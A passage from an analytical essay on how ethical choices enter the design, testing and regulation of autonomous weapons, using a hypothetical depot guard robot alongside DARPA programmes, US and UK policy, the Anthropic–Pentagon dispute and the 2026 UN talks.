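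The proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a checker could always answer it, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping only if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. The result is certain but has limited practical force. Englert and colleagues call their case artificial and do not claim that a human guard would do better. An army can also refuse any software it cannot verify, whereas the robot in the example has to judge whatever arrives.

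### Matching a machine to a person

Engineers who cannot write the rules might instead copy the judgement of people whom others trust. In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tries this for battlefield triage, where competent people disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people difficult scenarios and record the spread of their responses. Researchers would then give an algorithm the same scenarios and see where its responses fell within that spread.

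The evaluation team describes each medic by a few attributes. "Merit focus" is how far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how far she favours her own unit. Two more cover her concern for her own safety and her readiness to leave current patients to search for others. The contractor Kitware explains its method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model scores each option on the attributes, and a formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the medic's.

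Suppose a medic scores 0.2 on merit and 0.7 on affiliation. Treating a comrade who caused the accident scores 0.1 and 0.9, and treating a blameless stranger with the same injuries scores 0.9 and 0.1. By the ordinary formula for distance:

- Comrade: √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22
- Stranger: √(0.7² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.92

The machine treats the comrade, as this medic probably would.

The approach has had some success. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Participants trusted an algorithm more if its decisions were closer to their own, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2). Those who chose to delegate picked the algorithm matched to them over an unadjusted one 85 percent of the time. The programme's second phase began in April 2025, and Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can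 Trust* (2026) describes its extension to cybersecurity.

British medics tried the same methods in October 2025. They decided whether to delegate to another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory. Dstl had not yet reported the findings when it described the trial in March 2026.

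Turek (2024), writing about the programme for DARPA, defines the trust it studies as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. That willingness doesn't make the decisions right. A medic who strongly favours her own unit may gladly delegate to a machine that does the same, but the stranger it leaves until last had no say in the matter. A robot matched to the depot's commander would similarly weigh soldiers against villagers as he does. Officials can use the method to learn how much competent people differ, but it doesn't determine whom the machine should resemble.

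### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA's ASIMOV programme deals directly with weapons. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The programme applies the standard of "military operational values", which DARPA's *ASIMOV* page defines as the principles and qualities that guide military personnel in operations. Adherence to the commander's intent is central. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, says the programme lasts 24 months, which would mean it ends around the close of 2026.

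Kitware holds one of the contracts. Its researchers and several partners published a DARPA-funded test method in May 2026. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts from five principles the Pentagon uses for AI, such as "reliable" and "governable", and breaks them down into 135 things a simulator can record. For example, a drone might have to detect a vehicle in at least half the camera frames in which it appears.

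Each test also has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In the team's example for spotting vehicles, this depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time from midday, and the easiest condition sets the score for the whole test. Thick fog at noon therefore scores 10, the lowest rating in the example, because the light is good. The rule is cautious, since a success never certifies the drone for more than the easiest condition it met. But these factors measure only how hard it is to see. The two gunmen behind the bus, on a clear day at noon, would also score 10, although military lawyers might disagree about whether to shoot. Users can adjust the tables, but they are then deciding what makes a situation ethically difficult.

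An official who sees only a drone's score could think it has improved when it has done worse. In one worked example, a drone passes every test in its first run and scores 30. In the second run it fails an easy test, which drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 percent.

The method produced one clearly useful result. The team ran a search drone through 215 simulated configurations. The drone recognised vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. People who disagree about how to weigh a civilian's life against a mission could still accept that conclusion.

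Researchers at the University of New South Wales, which also has an ASIMOV contract, have tried to automate the weighing. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) point out that nobody can personally judge all the choices in a large simulation. They propose that people design the ethical measures beforehand and pick from a shortlist of plans at the end. In between, the computer sets the weight of each measure by how much information it provides. They argue that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should get less weight.

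Giving little weight to a figure that hardly changes between plans makes sense for telling similar plans apart, because such a figure does not help to choose between them. It is perverse as a guide to what matters, since villagers' deaths would count least in a war where every plan killed a similarly large number of them. Akay and colleagues answer that a decision-maker has already approved the scale of each measure and built the measure's importance into it.

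One of their formulas also works against their stated aim. They write that a measure should not get a high weight if it varies equally under every plan, but the formula weights each measure by its entropy, which is greatest when the variation is equal. With two plans, a measure that varies equally under both has an entropy of 1, while a measure with nine times as much variance under one plan as under the other has an entropy of about 0.47. If these are the only two measures, the first gets 1 / 1.47, or 68 percent of the total weight. A commander who saw only the shortlist could not detect this problem with the weights.

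*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, calls benchmarks necessary before anyone uses these systems, but accepts that benchmarks cannot resolve disputes about moral responsibility, lawful action or human dignity.

### Finding conflicts between rules

The values that commanders choose for a robot may conflict. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find such conflicts before anyone builds the system. Engineers ask a range of people what the system should respect, turn the answers into goals, and turn the goals into rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless some other condition holds". A program then searches for situations in which two rules cannot both be followed.

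Their test case is a set of body sensors that monitor a patient's health. One rule requires an alert to a caregiver if a high-risk patient asks to stop monitoring. Another blocks the alert if the patient has asked for privacy and has not agreed to involve anyone else. Each rule is reasonable, but a single patient can trigger both. The program reports the conflict and traces it to the values behind the rules. People then negotiate a solution and record their reasons.

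For the depot robot, one rule might require a ten-second wait after a warning and another might require return fire within two seconds. The program would find that these rules conflict when a man starts shooting three seconds into the warning. Most people would probably agree to an exception to the wait in that case. Silva Junior and colleagues treat some constraints, such as safety and certification, as fixed "hard ethics", and values such as privacy and fairness as "soft ethics" that people may trade off. People may also disagree about what belongs in each group. An officer might want force protection to be fixed, while a villager might want the warning to be fixed.

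The program can find only conflicts between written rules. It would pass "Fire only at a score of 0.90 or more" because that rule contradicts nothing else in the specification. Yet in the earlier example, setting the threshold at 0.90 instead of 0.95 killed sixteen more villagers and saved thirty soldiers.

### Handing hard choices to people

Many engineers want a person to take over when the robot meets a difficult case. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and then call on human judgement. She thinks it is too late to restrict machines to giving advice, since banks already use algorithms to decide who gets a mortgage. She aims to make it safer for machines to decide for people.

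Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, in which she thinks a machine may toss a coin. At the fence, the robot's difficulty is usually uncertainty about whether the man is holding a rake or a rifle, which better evidence would settle. The hard choice comes much earlier, when officials choose between 0.90 and 0.95. They have months to think about it and can recognise that it is hard without a machine's help. Chang's proposal therefore suits the writing of the specification better than the robot's work at night. The gunmen behind the bus are an exception, because the robot would have to recognise on the spot that neither shooting nor holding fire was clearly better. Peggy Wu, a scientist at the ASIMOV contractor RTX, told The New Republic that it would be a first step towards introspection if a machine recognised that it could have acted otherwise. She added that representing doubt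 as probability quickly requires an enormous amount of computation.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher would sometimes give difficult choices to machines rather than people. He defines a tragic choice as one in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can reconcile them, so whoever decides is left with a moral stain. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by delegating it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Each strategy has drawbacks. Delegating to a person usually moves the burden to that person, but a machine can make the decision without the same psychological strain. This creates a "responsibility gap", meaning that nobody may be answerable for the outcome, which Danaher thinks is sometimes worth accepting.

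He accepts that delegation to machines is not always good, and that some designs make tragic choices harder for people, which creates what he calls a "meta-tragedy" for designers. The depot robot is probably such a design. It would spare the sentry who might otherwise have shot a farmer, but engineers and officials must now decide in advance how many farmers the robot may shoot, and they can't use darkness or fear as an excuse. The farmer's family would want someone to answer for his death. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that people would remain responsible because the weapon can act only within limits they gave it. He regards this as a reason against such weapons, since these people must take the blame for particular decisions they could neither predict nor control.

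### Who chooses the settings

A commander can adjust only what the designers have made adjustable. Suppose the robot has a single dial for the required score, which runs from 0.80 to 0.95 and is set to 0.90 at the factory. A commander can't raise the score to 0.99 or set a different one for children. Most commanders will be busy with other things and leave the dial at 0.90, so the engineers' choice will apply at most depots.

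Bellaby points to a larger choice of the same kind. Before anyone programs a weapon to follow ethical rules, someone must decide whether to base those rules on Kant's absolute prohibitions, a utilitarian sum of gains and losses, or just war theory. A commander who receives a robot built to add up harms can change how much each harm counts, but cannot make the robot follow absolute prohibitions instead.

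The army could avoid much of this by approving the range and the default itself. The designers would then list every adjustable value, explain what each setting is likely to do to villagers and soldiers, and ask an official to decide. The conditional version of the separation claim requires this. It works for choices the designers have noticed, but the ethical governor's designers might not have thought to ask anyone about the order in which the governor tried its weapons.

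An operator may not have time to judge every case the robot refers to her. A man running at five metres a second covers the sixty metres from the road to the depot fence in twelve seconds. If the robot needs two seconds to score him and the operator needs eight to study the picture, she has two seconds left. If three men run at once, she can study only one of them. The designers must therefore decide what the robot does when she hasn't responded. If it must wait for her approval, two raiders may reach the fence while she looks at the third. If it fires unless she objects, it may shoot two people whom nobody has looked at.

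### When the radio link fails

If the link to the operator drops, the robot can't get instructions. Many machines have a safe state for such moments. A lift can stop and a train can brake, and the passengers are seldom in danger. An armed guard robot has no safe state, because it leaves the people who rely on it unprotected if it stops and endangers others if it keeps working.

Consider again 100 depots over ten years with the old camera, and suppose that the link is down a tenth of the time. About 400 harmless visitors and 600 raiders, in 200 raids, then come to the fences during outages. As before, every wrongful shot kills, and one missed raider in twenty kills a soldier. The designers have three obvious options:

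- **Stop.** The robot locks its gun and stays where it is. It shoots no villagers, but all 600 raiders get past it, and they kill 30 soldiers.
- **Retreat.** The robot drives back inside and soldiers take its place at the fence. Suppose they challenge everyone, shoot 2 harmless visitors in 1,000, miss 5 raiders in 100 and lose one of their own in every twentieth raid. They kill 0.8 villagers on average and lose 11.5 soldiers.
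- **Continue to defend.** The robot keeps firing at scores of 0.90 or more. It kills 2.4 villagers and misses 30 raiders, who kill 1.5 soldiers.

| Behaviour when the link fails | Villagers killed | Soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 30 |
| Retreat | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Continue to defend | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Stopping is safest for the villagers and most dangerous for the soldiers, and continuing to defend is the reverse. Someone who counts every death equally will want the robot to keep firing, but someone who thinks no machine should kill without supervision will want it to stop, and must accept 28.5 more soldiers' deaths to spare 2.4 villagers. Each option also has dangers not in the table. Raiders could take the gun from a stopped robot, and a retreating one could run over a soldier in the dark.

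The enemy can change these figures. If raiders learn that the gun locks when the link drops, they will jam the radio before every raid. All 6,000 raiders expected over the ten years would then arrive during an outage, and 300 soldiers would die because the gun was locked, instead of 30. Some people who would have accepted 30 deaths would not accept 300.

Engineers can reduce the conflict, for example by adding a siren, which needs no radio link. If the siren woke the soldiers in time, perhaps only one missed raider in a hundred would kill someone. In the original case, 6 soldiers would then die if the robot stopped, so stopping would be better than retreating for both soldiers and villagers. Continuing to defend would still be safer for the soldiers than stopping, but more dangerous for the villagers.

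The commander could choose between those two in advance, or headquarters could choose for every depot. But the engineers still have to program what the robot does if nobody has chosen, or if a restart has wiped the setting. The engineers could replace the radio with a cable along the fence to prevent jamming, but raiders could still cut the cable.

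## Approving the weapon and agreeing rules between states

By the time senior officials consider the depot robot for approval, its designers have chosen a match score, a default setting and a response to a failed radio link. The officials may disagree about the ethics of war and still sign the same document. Governments attempt a similar agreement when they negotiate rules for every army's weapons. If people who disagree about ethics can agree on what a safe weapon must do, and mean the same thing by what they sign, that is practical evidence for the separation claim.

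### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A commander exercises judgment by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

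The engineering requirements are more specific. Teams must test hardware and software in realistic conditions and show that the weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from the operator. Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead the weapon to attack unintended targets.

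Under the military's safety standard, a project's own manager can sometimes accept a single hazard, but three very senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons as a whole, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They look at the design, the test plans and the legal review, and at whether any AI in the weapon conforms to the Pentagon's ethical principles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these senior reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but only if their targets are objects. The depot robot selects people, so it would need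 both reviews.

Suppose the reviewers ask whether the gun's designers have minimised the failures that could kill a villager. Raising the required score would reduce wrongful shots, and locking the gun permanently would end them. Nobody reads the directive as requiring a gun that never fires, so "minimise" must mean something like "reduce as far as is reasonable, given what the weapon is for". The reviewers must then decide how much of the sentries' protection it is reasonable to give up, and the directive gives no figure.

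The word "appropriate" leaves a similar gap. One reviewer may think that an operator must look at every figure before the gun fires. Another may think it is enough that an informed commander chose the score. Both can sign a statement that the robot allows appropriate levels of human judgment, and their disagreement will show only when they have to decide whether it may fire while the radio link is down. The wording is loose for a good reason, since a gun with four seconds to stop a missile needs different supervision from a sentry robot beside a road. But the reviewers cannot work out the right level for the depot from the directive alone.

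In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems that would start work by October 2027.

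### What the Senate panel approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements meant to make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism, and they would have to receive enough data to monitor it. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

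Much of this fits the separation claim well. A tester can check whether a stop button works without having a view on the war. Human performance is very hard to use as a benchmark because error rates are missing, and the register would supply some of them. Democrats wrote most of the text and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The two parties did not have to agree on how many autonomous weapons the country should have, although the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

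Some of the requirements still leave decisions to the people who apply them. At the depot, an operator had two seconds left to stop a shot after studying the picture. A working stop button satisfies the wording, but somebody must decide whether two seconds is long enough, and a longer pause gives raiders more time to reach the fence. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons are robust enough "to minimize failures". The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Testers would then run fewer trials, and reviewers would have to approve weapons while knowing less about them.

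One clause of the draft forbids the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however low the software's error rate. Members of both parties had sought this rule in 2023. It rests on a value judgement that senators with very different politics share, so a design team could treat it as fixed. The committee did not take up a senator's separate proposal to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

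### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They cover all military AI, including software that plans repairs, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. As part of the engineering, teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, alongside safety and legal ones, and each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for this. The rules apply five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

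Reliability is therefore only one of five things a British team must consider. The robot that shot far more farmers carrying tools than the sentries did made exactly as many mistakes overall, so a team that looked only at its total error rate could call it as reliable as a sentry. Under the British principles, the team would also have to consider how unevenly the harm fell. The principles make it harder for the team to overlook that it is deciding whether the farmers' extra risk is acceptable, but they do not determine the answer.

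British policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that watching a weapon in real time is sometimes unnecessary or a hindrance. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for judgment as the American "appropriate", so an official in either country could approve the depot robot with or without a lock that works when the radio link fails. The more important difference is when teams consider ethics. An American team encounters the ethical principles as one item on the reviewers' list, while a British team is supposed to have recorded its ethical risks long before anyone senior sees the design.

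### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also refuse their approval. Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to change those terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), and added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not exist yet.

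In the same statement, Amodei allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Someone who thought that no machine should ever choose whom to kill could not have made that offer. The company did not object to military work in general either. According to InternetUA's summary, American forces used its chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. By contrast, Amodei objected to surveillance on the grounds of democratic values, and a more accurate system for watching citizens would have strengthened that objection.

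The company's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability and partly about oversight, but it also depended on value judgments. Amodei did not give an error rate at which Claude would become reliable enough, and any such figure would depend on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a failure to attack a legitimate target. The Pentagon might have accepted the same test results and judged Claude reliable enough. A company that withholds a product from a lawful customer has also decided that the possible harm matters more than the customer's wishes.

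Officials said they had no wish to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but they insisted on being free to use Claude for every lawful purpose. They did not argue that it was accurate enough. They then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

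Both rulings concerned who may restrict the use of a model and how the government may respond, and neither established how often Claude would attack the wrong target. The government has a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that soldiers could die if a supplier altered or withdrew a model during a battle. Still, a fuze maker that knows its fuzes fail in extreme cold ought to say so, but normally the army decides what to do about the warning. Some of the strongest critics of autonomous weapons also dislike leaving the decision to suppliers. Varella cites five academics, including Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who argue that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable demands by governments.

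OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. Its reported contract bars the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Two people who disagree completely about such weapons could both accept that sentence, because its effect depends on other documents. The main Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgment, which is not obviously the same as human control, and was soon due for revision. If the Pentagon loosened its policy, OpenAI's limit would loosen too, even if the contract stayed the same.

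### What better reliability would change

Amodei's main objection would disappear if the machines became good enough, and so might part of the public's opposition. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka used a survey experiment on a large sample of Americans to test three worries about autonomous weapons: that they cause accidents, that nobody is responsible for the results, and that killing by machine is an affront to human dignity. People's attitudes depended significantly on whether they thought the weapons were more likely to make mistakes than weapons under human control. There was only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more opposed.

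Ipsos polled people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons in December 2020, and about three in five opposed their use. In an earlier Ipsos poll, covering 26 countries, about two-thirds of opponents objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half objected that the weapons would be unaccountable.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. People may give a moral reason when a pollster offers one and still soften if they learn that the machine would kill fewer civilians. An invented experiment at the depot shows how researchers could separate the groups. They ask 300 people, divided at random into three equal groups, to choose between a robot that fires by itself and one that an operator controls:

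| Mistakes by the autonomous robot | Choose the autonomous robot | Choose the operated robot |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the operated robot | 30 | 70 |
| Half as many | 55 | 45 |
| A tenth as many | 60 | 40 |

Reducing mistakes from an equal number to half as many wins over about 25 people in 100, whose main concern was presumably safety. A further large improvement wins over only five more. The remaining 40 may believe that no machine should choose whom to kill, or they may doubt the figures. The researchers would have to ask them which, because better evidence might persuade those who doubt the figures but would not persuade the others.

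More reliable software would address the concern of a farmer who fears that the robot will mistake his hoe for a rifle. It would partly address the concern of an engineer who expects raiders to learn how to fool the cameras, because software that works well against last year's tactics may not work against new ones. It would not give a bereaved family someone to hold responsible, though fewer families would be in that position. It would not satisfy people who reject killing by machine on principle. It could also strengthen the objection that Heller found most persuasive, that such weapons may make democracies more willing to go to war.

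### What the UN draft required

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocol on mines sets the failure limits described earlier. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding.

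The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), takes its name from the abbreviation for the group and for lethal autonomous weapons systems. It would prohibit the use of such a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to ensure it:

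- A responsible chain of command, in which people assess what the law requires and give due regard to ethical considerations.
- Limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself.
- No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without a person's involvement, including through learning during use.
- A way to switch the weapon off in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself.
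- A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

Engineers could build several of these limits into the depot robot. Its software could confine the gun to a strip beside the fence between dusk and dawn, and lock it after three bursts until a person had looked at the pictures. The draft names the kinds of limit a state should set but doesn't specify the figures, so a state could permit three bursts or thirty and satisfy the same provision. Poland and Portugal might agree that the number of bursts must be limited but want very different limits.

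The last item on the list could determine whether the robot is allowed to exist, depending on what "objects" means. If it means things and not people, the gun could never fire at a raider, but it could if the drafters used the word loosely for any military target. A team building the robot from this text would need to ask the drafters which they meant.

The draft also has separate provisions on testing, under which states should run realistic simulations, train operators, and take steps against bias in data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. These provisions resemble those in the American directive. States discussed the draft line by line in January and March 2026, and support grew for starting negotiations based on it. More than 70 states had backed the idea by 4 September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

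The wording about people was harder to agree on. At the March session, Varella reports, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. Some states argued that human control was not a term of existing law. Pakistan replied that what mattered was whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words had appeared before.

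### What states adopted in September

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They kept a good deal. Besides characterising the weapons and confirming that the laws of war apply to them, the report provides for legal reviews and measures against bias, and affirms that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. But several passages disappeared, as delegations complained the following week in a session transcribed by the United Nations:

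| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human part | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Left out |
| Effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Changes to the mission by the weapon itself | No significant change without a person | Left out |

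A later draft, from June 2026, had also recognised that weapons need to be predictable and reliable and their actions traceable, but this wording was later removed too. Brazil said every earlier draft had included these terms, but the December draft contains none of them and refers only to effects that people can anticipate. Ireland regretted losing these terms, the role of ethical perspectives, and a requirement to review weapons again after modification. Panama and Cuba also objected to the loss of the ethical language.

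Austria blamed last-minute changes on "a few delegations" without naming them. The Washington Post identified them as the American and Russian delegations, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The two delegations also removed a requirement that people review AI-selected targets before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). InternetUA adds that the changes were made behind closed doors over about 15 hours, and that each of the two countries had around ten lawyers there, nearly twice as many as other delegations. Smaller delegations could not keep up. The public record confirms the deletions, but the evidence for who demanded them comes mostly from the newspaper's sources.

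Lucas hoped that people who disagreed about ethics could at least agree on weapons that were safe and reliable, but "reliable" and "predictable" were deleted along with the ethical language. The deletion is better evidence of disagreement about international commitments than of disagreement about whether weapons should work. No government argued for unreliable weapons. The Pentagon lists "reliable" among its own principles for AI, and its directive requires weapons to work as expected. A government can hold itself to a standard at home and still refuse to let other governments hold it to the same one, for instance because it fears that rivals will ignore the standard or exploit it in court.

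The United States delegate gave a more modest explanation in the September session, saying that the group had run out of time to agree on some topics, such as when states should review a modified weapon. The delegate also praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. Russia said that existing law already covered the weapons fully and that it saw no convincing case for further limits or bans. It also said that the weapons could make war less harmful and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different threats.

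### Agreement on words

The adopted phrase, "control and human judgment", applies "human" only to judgment. That may explain how the United States, which had rejected "human control" in March, could accept the phrase in September. Italy, by contrast, described the result as recognising "human judgment and control", which implies that a person must exercise both.

Turkey explained how it read the phrase before the adoption, in another session transcribed by the United Nations. It understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and no duty to keep a person in constant direct control throughout a weapon's use. It took the word "must" in the report to mean only what each state's existing obligations require. Austria told the following week's meeting that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

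Suppose a Turkish and an Austrian official both apply the report to the depot robot when its radio link has failed and a man is climbing the fence. The Turkish official could argue that people exercised control and judgment when they set the score, the area and the hours, so the gun may fire. The Austrian official could argue that nobody is in control now, so the gun must lock. Both governments joined the consensus, but firing puts villagers in more danger and locking puts soldiers in more danger.

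The agreed characterisation leaves a similar question open. It refers to "weapons and technological components operating together", a phrase Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not operate without them. A weather station that helps a missile battery would have been excluded, since the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. Sari doubts this, because a loose network of sensors can also operate together with a gun. If the army put a traffic counter on the village road and later fed its data to the robot, the counter might now be part of a weapon and need a legal review.

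People who agreed that a shell should not explode in storage wanted the same fuze for different reasons, but the governments that agreed on a sentence in Geneva may want different robots. Critics can still quote the sentence against a government that uses a weapon with no human judgment at all, and negotiators can start from it. But an engineer could not use it to write a radio link requirement that all the signatories would accept.

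### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the affirmation that people must keep control and judgment in the use of force, but regretted that the September report mostly recalls general rules and does not specify what those who develop and use the weapons should do. Since 2021 it has called for prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed or used to attack people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by target, place, time and scale, and require human supervision. The September report includes neither prohibition, though the committee told the meeting that the one on unpredictable weapons had received broad support.

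A team could make a weapon comply with the first prohibition by making its effects predictable enough, although people would still argue about how predictable that is. No change to the depot robot's software would satisfy the second, because the robot's purpose is to shoot people. The Red Cross bases that prohibition largely on ethical concerns about leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. A government that rejects those concerns may accept every safety requirement in the Red Cross's proposal and still refuse to sign.

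### The November conference

The parties met again from 16 to 21 November 2026, at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty and criticises both countries, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever one thinks of the outcome. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night a "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, but both were gone by half past three.

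The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia repeated that existing law was enough and argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Swiss hosts, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

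Singapore had made the best case for patience in September. Its delegate said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build and use most of these weapons stayed out of it. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the bans on mines and cluster munitions went ahead without the largest military powers, although both treaties have since lost members.

An army that orders the depot robot in 2027 will therefore have no internationally agreed limit on how often the robot may shoot the wrong person, and no agreed rule on whether it may fire without its operator. The army will have the laws of war, its own government's policy, and a sentence about control and human judgment that rival states have also accepted.
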